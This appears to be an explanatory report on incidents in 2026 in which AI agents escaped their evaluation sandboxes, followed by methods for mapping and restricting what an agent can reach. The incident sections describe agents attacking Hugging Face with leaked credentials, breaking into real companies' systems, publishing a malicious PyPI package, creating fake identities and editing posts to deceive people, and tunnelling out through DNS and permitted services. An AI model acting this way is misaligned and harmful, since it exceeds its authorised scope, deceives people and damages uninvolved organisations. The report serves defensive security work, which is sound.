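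Investigators disagree about what the agents hoped to find. OpenAI describes the behavior as cheating by looking for solutions online. The Decoder, reporting on Hugging Face's forensic analysis, also describes the goal as stealing test solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and were less interested in finding solutions. Many of them already had the flags and believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution, but records of other models' runs might show them what the scorer accepted.

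METR's explanation fits the order of events better, since agents that could generate any flag had little use for an answer key. It also rests on the agents' written reasoning, which METR read or had other models summarize. But each explanation can be true of different agents, and METR did find some that were looking for solutions to specific tasks. Keeping answers off the internet would have removed one reason to attack Hugging Face, but agents trying to understand the scorer would still have had a reason to attack it.

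The agents' search seems to have found little of use. The coordinating agent hoped Hugging Face might even host the programs it was supposed to attack, but lost interest when other agents found no connection.

### Exposed credentials

The restricted datasets required an account, and the agents obtained credentials for other people's accounts. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had permission to write to the site and posted the credentials on the message board. Once OpenAI's agents had outbound access, they could reach credentials that people with no connection to OpenAI had published by mistake.

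Agents had done something similar in May, during an unrelated research job that allowed them to view the web through a controlled cache. They found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository and set up a relay for web traffic. OpenAI found no evidence linking this episode to the July attack.

Early on July 11, an agent used its new access to upload a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal files when they processed it. The files included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, copied private data and downloaded four private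 code repositories. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

The attack also affected other organizations. The agents took over a testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left accessible without a login, and used it as a base. They stored files and stolen credentials in a stranger's account on another platform. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

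METR attributes about 95% of the agents to the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. It attributes about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing without its usual cyber safeguards. Early on July 12, most of the agents on the board abruptly stopped, and METR could not determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs and did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20.

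The attack required a combination of impossible tasks, a package service that could connect outward, a place to exchange messages, keys that users had leaked, and flaws in Hugging Face's software. Someone reviewing any one of these alone could reasonably have rated it a modest risk.

### Real systems treated as permitted

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cyber tests. It found three incidents in July and a fourth in August, involving seven runs in all. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve hidden data from a target machine. One outside firm, Irregular, had built all the exercises.

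Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the fault that the three incidents shared. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. No prompt named the systems in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag, so the only intended limit was a network boundary that did not exist.

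Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the seven runs. Its goal was to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model spent most of its time on the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real business with nearly the same name. Across the four runs, it extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of the business's production data, and in at least one run it deleted a user's account. The model recognized in every run that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

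Claude Mythos 5 had to break into another fictional company. It found setup instructions for the company's developers that included installing a software package that did not exist. The model planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and wait for the target to install it. Publishing required an account, so the model spent hours trying to get an email address and a phone number, and even looked for money to pay for one. Early on, it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then decided that the registry was probably a simulation. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company that was scanning new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that scanner to enter the security company's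 live database.

In the third incident, the exercise automatically shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet, and tested whether what it saw was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It then scanned about 9,000 possible targets, mistook the neighboring machines for targets assigned to other contestants, and broke into one organization's systems. Eventually it recognized the name of a real company and stopped.

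The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognized that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured. It tried seven more times. Between attempts, it explored its surroundings and found a working password in a file on an outside party's machine. The model gained administrator access, collected more credentials, weakened the system's settings and read one person's private information. A working quit command might well have prevented the incident, which Anthropic considers less worrying than the others, largely because the model tried to give up.

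Anthropic disclosed further cases in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune described one case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's filters or staff marked it as spam. Anyone can fill in a public form, so the model didn't need a stolen credential or a security flaw. Haiku models are Anthropic's smaller models, so this type of incident does not depend on exceptional hacking ability.

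### Conflicting instructions

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had asked for the developers' cyber safeguards to be switched off to measure what the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet between July 25 and 28. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

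Out-of-scope actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) and in 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (about 3%). The gap is large, but the incidents were not independent. Most of the actions came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, and some later agents reused what it had left behind.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages to real people, some with harmful files attached, and planted text intended to manipulate other people's AI coding tools. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI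 found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI attributes the behavior to several causes. The challenge was difficult and the agents were persistent. Nobody had told them not to use the open internet against others or deceive people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. Such an agent cannot follow both the instruction to finish the task and the instruction to stay within its limits. If nobody has told it which comes first, its training determines which one it follows.

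A similar conflict can arise in ordinary work. An OpenAI model posted a result on NanoGPT, a small language model popular for training experiments, to GitHub, although its operator had told it to use only Slack, a workplace messaging service. People who work on NanoGPT in public usually share their results through GitHub, and this custom probably conflicted with the operator's instruction. Posting there would have been correct for most users, and was out of scope only because this operator had named a different channel.

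Instructions can also conflict with the facts. Anthropic's prompts described an environment without internet access, but the tools provided it. A model that finds a working connection can conclude that the prompt is wrong or that the internet is fake, and believing the internet is fake allows it to continue.

### Whether the setup or the model was at fault

Anthropic has given two different answers to this question. In July, when it knew of three incidents, it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had misinformed the models, and because cyber exercises often contain realistic details, a realistic target did not prove that a system was real. The models had used basic techniques and an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to escape. Claude had pursued no goal beyond the exercise. The newest of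 the three models had stopped when it recognized a real company, which Anthropic took as a tentative sign of improvement.

By September, Anthropic had decided that this account was too generous. It still considered the open connection the proximate cause, but it now also blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

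Some of its evidence comes from showing the models their own observations out of context. Separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at the tool outputs from the incident one at a time and judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labeled only 1% that way. The research model showed a smaller gap, 66% against 31%, while it was testing whether the internet was real. These comparisons probably overstate the bias, because the copies had not read the prompt, and a person assured that there was no internet access would also need more evidence to believe there was.

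Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, adding signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs, so its stated belief that it was in a simulation does not seem to have driven its behavior. When told bluntly that the host was on the public internet, the model did not publish by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

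The most encouraging example from July also proved hard to reproduce. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the moment it recognized a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation cannot explain Opus 4.7's conduct, because when asked during its attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. It assumed the company had agreed to take part because the company was reachable from the exercise network, and it almost never questioned that assumption.

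The two readings are compatible, because the harm probably required both the misconfiguration and the model's conduct. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. With a more careful model, the same misconfiguration would have been a minor fault for somebody to fix. Operators have good reason to work on the setup first, because they can check a network connection before a run, while nobody can reliably predict what a model will do 20 hours into a failing task. But this only affects what to repair first, and doesn't make the model's conduct any better.

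The incidents at OpenAI and AISI make it harder to put most of the blame on the setup. In some of AISI's runs, agents acted out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. OpenAI's agents had explicit instructions about which method to use, wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and attacked it anyway. OpenAI calls the behavior misaligned but stresses the unusual combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. Anthropic's incidents reflect least badly on the models, because no prompt had stated a scope.

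### Limits of the record

Almost all the detailed cases come from cybersecurity tests in which operators told the agents to break into something, switched off safeguards that the public versions have, and let them run for hours or days on very hard tasks. These cases probably overstate how often agents leave their scope in everyday use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions from its products. Serious incidents were rare even in cyber tests. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six that had compromised outside organizations, about one in 23,500. But in most of those runs, the agent may never have faced an obstacle and an open route at the same time.

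Other biases make the record too small. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, and the two affected organizations it could contact in July had not noticed anything. Companies that deploy agents for ordinary work rarely keep and search transcripts on this scale, and they have little reason to publish what they find. An agent that posts to the wrong channel or fills in the wrong form may never attract attention, so the shortage of everyday cases is weak evidence that they are rare. The record can show which routes are possible, but not how often agents take them in a particular deployment.

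The table sorts the cases by type of route, and an incident that involved several types appears more than once.

| Type of route | Case | Intended limit | Result | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared supporting service | OpenAI's package service, May to July | Install packages, with no direct internet access | Internet access for agents in May and again in July; outage on July 4 | Service with its own outbound access; flaws in its software |
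| Messages from other agents | OpenAI's message board, July | Each agent works alone | About 700 agents join the attack on Hugging Face | Shared space that agents could write to; impossible tasks |
| Messages from other agents | AISI test, July | Solve the challenge within the simulated network | Later agents reuse accounts and files | Public posts that outlasted the run |
| Published answers | OpenAI's agents search Hugging Face | Use only the specified vulnerability | Copies of private datasets | Impossible tasks; belief that a scorer would check the method |
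| Exposed credentials | OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | No access to outside systems | Code run on 41 machines; four private repositories copied | Leaked user keys; flaws in Hugging Face's software |
| Exposed credentials | Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | No internet access | Administrator access to an outside system; one person's data read | Open connection; broken exit command |
| Real system treated as permitted | Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | No internet access | Access to production data; a user account deleted | Open connection; similar company name; no stated scope |
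| Real system treated as permitted | Claude Mythos 5 on PyPI | No internet access | Malicious package on 15 systems; entry to a company's database | Open connection; biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Real system treated as permitted | Anthropic's research model | No internet access | Break-in at one organization | Open connection; target shut down mid-task |
| Real system treated as permitted | Claude Haiku 4.5, July | No false submissions to real websites | False tip to police, marked as spam | Live internet access |
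| Conflicting instructions | AISI test, July | Solve the challenge within the simulated network | Attempted attack on an open-source project; no harm found | Faulty prompts in some runs; open internet; persistence |
| Conflicting instructions | OpenAI model with a NanoGPT result | Post only to Slack | Result posted to GitHub | Probably the project's custom against the operator's instruction |

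## Mapping everything an agent can reach

OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a service they were meant to use. OpenAI calls such routes "transitive paths", and an operator who lists only the systems it gave an agent will miss them. The list must also include whatever those systems can reach, then whatever can be reached from there, until nothing new turns up. No configuration file contains such a list, so someone has to build it.

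### Systems, links and conditions

The list fits naturally into a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a system, such as a repository or a database, and the whole internet can count as one point. An arrow from system A to system B means that an agent that can use A can read or affect B through it. The arrows have a direction because influence often runs only one way. For example, changing a file in a repository may start a build server that cannot change the file.

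A link works only under certain conditions, which are of three kinds:

- Open connection: the network lets one system contact the other.
- Credential held: the agent, or the system it is working through, has a key that the next system accepts.
- Flaw required: the link exists only if some piece of software has a fault.

The agent's reach is every system at the end of a chain of links whose conditions all hold. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorization in agent systems, describes a similar measure of an action's "blast radius": all the resources that a user or program can access in a graph of permissions. Calculating the reach takes four steps:

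1. Start with the agent and the credentials it holds.
2. Add every system at the end of a link whose conditions hold.
3. Add any credentials the agent can read in those systems.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing.

The process always ends, because a company has a finite number of systems and credentials and no step removes one already reached. A computer can do it quickly even for a large company, and most of the work is collecting the links.

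Links that require a flaw are hard to map because nobody knows which undiscovered flaws exist. It helps to calculate the reach twice, once with only the links that work as designed and once as if every flaw-dependent link were also open. The first result covers what an agent can reach with ordinary requests, and the second is closer to what a persistent agent with strong hacking skills might reach.

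### Drawing the map

The procedure has five steps:

1. List what the task needs.
2. List the agent's tools, network destinations, files and credentials.
3. Add what each of those systems can reach in turn.
4. Mark which links somebody intended.
5. Check the map against live tests and logs.

Suppose a software company has a coding agent that fixes bugs reported by staff. The operator first lists what the task requires, because an operator who starts from the agent's existing access will tend to justify all of it. For this task, the agent needs to read one ticket, edit one project's files, download packages and call the model. The operator names actions as well as systems, so they write "read this ticket" rather than "issue tracker".

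Information about what the agent can reach is usually spread across several places. The harness configuration lists the tools, and the sandbox's network rules list the destinations. Keys may be in project folders or in environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. If the agent uses a browser, it can also reach every account the browser is logged in to. The company's agent can contact four systems: the repository, a package mirror (the company's own copy of public packages), the issue tracker, and a model gateway that passes prompts to the model.

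Each tool server needs its own entry in the map. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Each MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to the agent. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and other research that found MCP servers frequently run with broad access to their host machine. A tool that only converts file formats may therefore run on a server that can reach everything on that machine. Tool servers can also influence the agent, because the harness loads their tool descriptions into the prompt. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a study that found 47 malicious servers on public registries, some of which stole credentials or silently changed tool outputs.

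For the third step, the operator can ask each system's owner where the system connects, whose credentials it uses, and what it runs automatically when somebody changes its contents. The last question is most likely to reveal something new. In the example, whenever a file changes, the repository starts a build runner, a machine that compiles and tests the change. The runner can connect to staging (a rehearsal copy of the company's product), the production database and the internet. Separately, a developer once pasted a token for the company's chat workspace into a ticket.

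| Link | Conditions | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent → repository | open connection, agent's credential | yes |
| Agent → package mirror | open connection | yes |
| Agent → issue tracker | open connection, agent's credential | yes |
| Agent → model gateway | open connection | yes |
| Repository → build runner | open connection; starts when a file changes | yes |
| Build runner → staging | open connection, runner's credential | yes |
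| Build runner → production database | open connection, runner's credential | yes, for releases |
| Build runner → internet | open connection | no |
| Package mirror → upstream registry | open connection | yes |
| Upstream registry → internet | flaw required | no |
| Agent → chat workspace | open connection, token from a ticket | no |
| Chat workspace → file store | open connection, same token | no |

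The first round of the calculation finds the four systems the agent can reach directly. The second adds the build runner, the upstream registry (the public source from which the mirror copies packages) and the chat workspace, which the agent can enter because it has read the ticket. The third adds staging, the production database, the internet and the chat workspace's file store. The fourth adds nothing, so the agent can reach eleven systems in total.

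The last column marks single links as intended or not, but an operator also has to judge whole paths, because intended links can combine into a path nobody intended. The company meant repository changes to start the runner, and it meant the runner to update the production database for releases. Together, these two links let the agent affect production, which nobody meant it to do. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping a graph of who delegated authority to whom separate from a graph of where information can flow, because a route in the second is not evidence of permission in the first.

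*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example of a permission graph. A link in the graph means that one user, agent or resource may access or influence another. For example, user A has a link to their own calendar but not to user B's. Comparing such a graph link by link with the map of reach shows the gap between R and P.

### Checking the map

A map built from documents and interviews records what people believe about their systems, which may be wrong. One way to check it is to try harmless connections from inside the sandbox, including to systems that should be unreachable. Loading one public web page this way would have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's cyber tests. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet paths before the tests would have helped to expose it sooner.

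But simple probes find only simple paths. In October 2026, OpenAI set its strongest models to attack the rebuilt environment in which it trains and tests other models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate across tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had already spent months closing such paths, and its engineers knew the environment well, so an ordinary company's first map will probably miss more.

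As a second check, the operator can compare the map with logs. If a log contains a connection that is not on the map, the map is incomplete. The operator needs logs from the sandbox, the mirror, the build runner and any other system that makes connections for the agent. In the worked example, the sandbox's log alone would show the request to the mirror but not what the mirror did next.

A log search can also miss incidents if it covers only the systems thought to be connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed an incident because it relied on an AI agent to find the tests in which Claude could have had internet access, and the agent overlooked some. The second search scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public network addresses, whether or not the tests were known to be connected.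 Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The second search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. An operator checking a map should likewise search the logs of systems that supposedly have no connection, since those are the systems where a mistake in the map would matter.

### What each cut removes

The map also shows how much a proposed restriction would achieve. In the example, the company makes three changes in turn.

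| Change | Systems the agent can still reach | No longer reachable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | none |
| Cut the build runner's three links | 9 | staging, production database |
| Freeze the package mirror | 7 | upstream registry, internet |
| Remove the token from the ticket | 5 | chat workspace, file store |

Cutting three links removes only two systems, because the internet remains reachable through the mirror. Freezing the mirror, so that it serves the packages it already has but fetches no new ones, closes this second path. If the company had frozen the mirror first, the count would have dropped only from eleven to ten, because the runner would still have had its internet connection. When two paths lead to the same place, closing only one achieves little, and someone who measures each change separately might conclude that neither is worth making.

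The link that depends on a flaw matters most after the first cut. If the company had left it off the map, it would have counted eight systems instead of nine, and the internet would have appeared unreachable.

The agent can still reach five systems, one more than it started with. The build runner no longer gives access to other systems, but it still runs the agent's code outside the sandbox. A new connection added to the runner next year would therefore extend the agent's reach, even if nobody changed the agent's settings.

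The counts don't measure danger. "Internet" counts as one of the eleven systems, but it covers millions of machines, as well as accounts whose owners have published their passwords by mistake. Removing an agent's access to the production database probably reduces the danger more than removing its access to staging, although each lowers the count by one.

### Whether a right can leak

Calculating reach is easy as long as the links stay fixed, but agents can change them. On July 19, agents that had gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure created public load balancers, which accept outside traffic and pass it inward, potentially exposing some internal systems to the internet. During the Hugging Face attack, agents used stolen credentials to enroll an outside machine in the company's private network. Neither link existed when the runs began. An operator of such a system would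 want to know whether any sequence of changes could give the agent a particular right.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) traces this question to Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman, who modeled permissions as a table in 1976. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might act on, and each cell lists rights such as read or write. The table can be changed only by a fixed set of commands. If certain rights are present, a command can add or delete rights, or create or remove rows and columns. For example, a command might allow a file's owner to let another user read it. The safety question is whether some sequence of commands, starting from the present table, could put a given right into a cell that lacks it.

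Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question correctly for every system. Their proof constructs a table that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The rights in the cells record the machine's memory, the commands carry out its steps, and a chosen right leaks exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that answered the safety question for every system could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

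The theorem rules out a universal method, but many particular systems still have clear answers. If nobody can create new users or objects, for example, the number of possible tables is finite and a computer could in principle check them all, though there may be far too many in practice. Another way out is to restrict the commands. In the take-grant model, which researchers developed at about the same time, rights spread by two main rules:

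- Take: if A has the "take" right over B, A can acquire any right that B has.
- Grant: if A has the "grant" right over B, A can give B any right that A has.

Users and programs can also create new objects and give up rights. Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed in 1977 that a computer can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a right can leak in this model. In the worked example, an agent whose code runs on the build runner in effect has the take right over the runner. The runner can write to the production database, so by the take rule the agent can too.

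If everything in the graph can act and is willing to cooperate, a right can move in either direction along a take or grant link, because the two parties can create a new object that both can use and pass the right through it. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they posted credentials on Artifactory for other agents. Assuming full cooperation is pessimistic for a company's staff, who would mostly refuse. It is reasonable for a build server, which runs whatever it receives, and after July 2026 it seems reasonable for copies of the same model.

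The take-grant model leaves out software flaws, and real cloud platforms have many more than two rules. For most operators, links missing from the map are likely to be a bigger problem than undecidability. The theory still gives operators a reason to stop agents from creating accounts, keys and network connections, because a system is much easier to analyze when agents can't create them.

### Existing tools

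Large cloud providers offer analyzers that calculate network reachability. Amazon's Reachability Analyzer, for example, uses a customer's routing tables and firewall rules to determine whether traffic could get from one machine to another, without sending any. It reports either the route or the component that blocks it. This is far more reliable than having a person read hundreds of rules. But these analyzers trace traffic only as far as the program that receives it. In the worked example, the analyzer would correctly find no route between the agent and the internet. It could also find a route from the agent to the mirror and another from the mirror to the registry, but to join the two, somebody would have to know that the mirror makes requests on the agent's behalf.

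Attack graphs do join such steps. Parisel credits early versions to Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik and to Sheyner and colleagues. Each link represents an action an attacker could take and specifies what that action requires, such as a password or a vulnerable program. The result of one action can meet the requirements of the next. BloodHound, a tool released in 2016, applies a similar idea to accounts and permissions in Windows networks, and both attackers and defenders use it to find chains that lead to administrator rights. These methods need a list of possible actions, so they handle known flaws well but cannot include previously unknown ones like those OpenAI's agents found.

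*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to agents. It draws a graph of an agent's software from its code and configuration. It marks which components have suspected weaknesses and where the safeguards are, then looks for paths from outside input to dangerous operations such as running commands. For each path, it writes a realistic conversation and runs the agent to see whether the dangerous operation occurs.

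AgentLens took about 40 minutes to test each of five popular open-source agents, including Aider and Cline. It confirmed vulnerabilities in 44 of roughly 70 candidate paths, or about 63%. The other paths may be closed, or the tests may have failed to get through them. The study also can't show how many real paths the graphs missed. On a sixth program, Langflow, AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, compared with 3 for an earlier testing tool and none for one that only reads code. The comparison comes from the system's creators and covers one program, but it supports checking a map by running the agent. AgentLens stops at the edge of the agent's software, so it would not find the production database behind a build runner.

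Other projects inventory tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) analyzed 90,200 tools on 10,121 MCP servers and graphed how one tool's output could feed another. Its scanner separates suspected problems from those it confirmed in a sandbox. Some links appear only while an agent is running, because the model or the user chooses to combine two tools that were developed independently. An agent with 20 tools has 380 possible ordered pairs, which is too many to review by hand and more than anyone is likely to have planned.

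*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a wider inventory called Agent-BOM, named after the "bill of materials" that lists a product's parts. It is a single graph of the agent's code, model and tools and of what happens during a run, including goals, actions and content from outside. An auditor can use the graph to trace a harmful action back to the document that prompted it.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that builds its graph as the agents work. In the paper's example, a user asks one agent to read a new text message. The message contains an instruction to ask a second agent, which manages the phone's settings, to uninstall an app. When the first agent passes this on, the system adds the second agent to the graph and can detect that the user's request has led to something the user did not ask for. The graph can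 therefore include links that nobody predicted. However, the system resets the graph after each round, so it would probably not connect an agent that leaves a note on a shared server with one that finds it the next day.

A complete map of a large company may have too many links to review, and Parisel offers a way to rank them. The method arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, and scores each pair of resources by how high their closest common parent is. A pair whose only common parent is the whole company scores 0.5, and each level further down divides the score by four. A multiplier between 1 and 2 raises the score for sensitive resources. Two ordinary resources in different departments score 0.5, while two of the most sensitive ones in the same department score 0.25. The operator chooses a threshold and reviews the connections between agents that score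 above it. The multipliers are judgment calls that aren't based on incident data, and Parisel presents the score as a measure of configuration risk, so a low score is a poor reason to leave a link off the map.

### How maps go wrong

Shared credentials hide links between agents. A map of any one OpenAI workload would have shown the shared Artifactory login as an ordinary link to a package service. Parisel's graph represents agents as points, and it can connect one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read. If OpenAI had drawn every such link, there would have been more than 1.4 million among the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board. A credential can also give access to far more than its name suggests. At Hugging Face, an agent took a single secret belonging to a tool that manages access to server clusters and used it to list about 54 destinations.

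Permissions inherited from a user are easy to miss because no key appears in the agent's configuration. An agent that works in a person's browser can use every site where that person is logged in, so the same agent has a different reach for each person who runs it. If a company maps its support agent's reach using a trainee's account and then lets an administrator run the agent, the map will omit anything that only the administrator can reach. The safest approach is to map the agent's reach for the most privileged person who will run it.

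Operators can't list unknown flaws, but they can ask what an agent could reach if it took control of each system it has access to, and add those routes to the map as flaw-dependent links. In the worked example, the model gateway has no outgoing links only because the company runs the model itself. If the gateway sent prompts to an outside provider, a flaw in the gateway might reopen the path to the internet even after all three cuts. Assuming a flaw in every system makes almost everything reachable, so this exercise is better for deciding which services to isolate first than for judging whether a deployment is acceptable.

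Maps also go out of date. OpenAI's network rules varied between workloads, so a map of one was little help with the next. New credentials can also appear during a test. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during AISI's July test, used a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public. A review before the run could have listed the open internet connection that GPT-5.6 Sol used to find the token, but not the token itself.

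Some gaps come from the way organizations divide the work. Neither Anthropic nor its test partner Irregular noticed the misunderstanding that had left the internet connection open until Anthropic searched its transcripts in July. Irregular's environment also gave OpenAI's models internet access after they had been told they had none, and one of them broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, when the company designed the test behind one of the incidents, it believed that no real entity had the fictional name.

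Mistakes like these are easy to make when the customer sees only the prompt and the model and the partner sees only the network, because each can reasonably assume that the other has dealt with the connection between them. A shared map would list a named owner for every link between the two sides, and a test that either side can run. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular plans to document its test setups and monitor its logs better. Irregular also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers have it. A partner that runs only some tests with a connection has to record which ones, and the customer has to check.

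## Limiting network and website access

A map of an agent's reach shows which links an operator could cut. Network links are usually the best place to start, because one firewall rule can put millions of machines out of reach. Operators usually have options between full access and none. The five common levels of access are listed here from strictest to loosest.

| Level | What the agent loses | Tasks it suits |
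|---|---|---|
| No network | Everything not already in the sandbox | Editing code whose libraries are installed; analyzing supplied files |
| Model connection only | The same | Cybersecurity tests; coding agents that run entirely inside the sandbox |
| Frozen copies of packages or pages | New versions and current information | Building software; practicing search and browsing |
| Allowlist through a proxy | Sites nobody listed in advance | Work with a few named live services |
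| Open browsing | Nothing | Research on current events; comparing shops; bookings |

An agent can work without network access even if its model runs in a distant data center. In many products, the harness sits outside the sandbox, exchanges text with the model, and sends only the model's commands inside. If the agent's whole program runs inside the sandbox, it needs a connection to the model. Anthropic made this the default for cybersecurity tests in August 2026. Under its rules for outside testers, the only connection allowed is to the model's API (the interface through which programs use the model), and testers must keep the API keys outside the environment.

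Frozen copies of internet material let an agent use it without a connection. The copies go out of date, and somebody has to decide beforehand what to include. These limits matter little for most programming, since a project normally specifies the versions of the libraries it uses. They matter more when the task is to install a security fix released that morning.

An allowlist lets the agent use live services, but only those the operator thought to include. Open browsing suits tasks where nobody can list the sites in advance, such as finding which suppliers have a part in stock. But it also exposes the agent to public forms, leaked passwords and hostile pages across the web.

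Stricter network limits can backfire if the operator keeps tasks that can no longer be solved. The trouble with OpenAI's package service began this way, with the spreadsheet task that needed files from Google Drive. An operator who tightens the network should therefore also remove those tasks or supply the missing files.

### Blocking by default

A firewall that blocks by default drops any connection that isn't on a list of permitted ones. The operator only has to foresee which destinations are necessary, not which are bad. A mistake in this list usually breaks a task, so somebody notices it, but a bad site left off a list of forbidden ones stays reachable without any sign of trouble.

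Website addresses make poor firewall rules because large sites share and change their numerical addresses. Operators therefore often use a proxy, a server that makes connections on the agent's behalf:

1. The firewall lets the sandbox contact the proxy and nothing else.
2. The agent asks the proxy for a site by name.
3. The proxy looks for the name on the allowlist and refuses the request if it is missing.
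4. If the name is there, the proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read the site's name but not which page the agent requests or what it sends. On some shared hosting networks, the request can go to a different customer's site from the one whose name the proxy reads. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check the full address and contents, but the operator has to make the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate, and some programs don't work with this setup.

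Blocking also has to cover DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Before a computer can open a website, it sends the site's name to a DNS server. If that server doesn't have the address, it forwards the query to a server run by the owner of the name. The query can therefore carry a message out, and the reply can carry one back, even if the firewall blocks every website. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* describes how an OpenAI agent practicing a search task used this route on September 20, 2026, to send questions to an outside chatbot. A sandbox that uses a proxy doesn't need outside DNS, because the proxy can look up the names itself.

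### Why an allowed domain can be a way out

An allowlist specifies which destinations an agent can reach, but an operator usually cares about what the agent does there and who else can see it. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes the package service Artifactory as the "only permitted network egress" for OpenAI's agents. Even with only one entry on the allowlist, the agents reached the internet through Artifactory.

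Some permitted sites host content from their users. Anyone can open an account, leave instructions or files for an agent to find, and collect whatever the agent posts. Such sites may also run users' programs. Hugging Face, for example, lets users host small applications, and the relay that OpenAI's agents set up in May was one of them. An allowlist that included Hugging Face as a source of datasets would have permitted every connection to that relay.

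Other sites, including translation services, link previewers and web archives, relay requests by design. According to OpenAI, one run during the July attack used a public screenshot service this way. The service loaded a page that gathered data from other sites, and the agent read the data from the screenshot. A proxy's log would have shown only a visit to the screenshot service.

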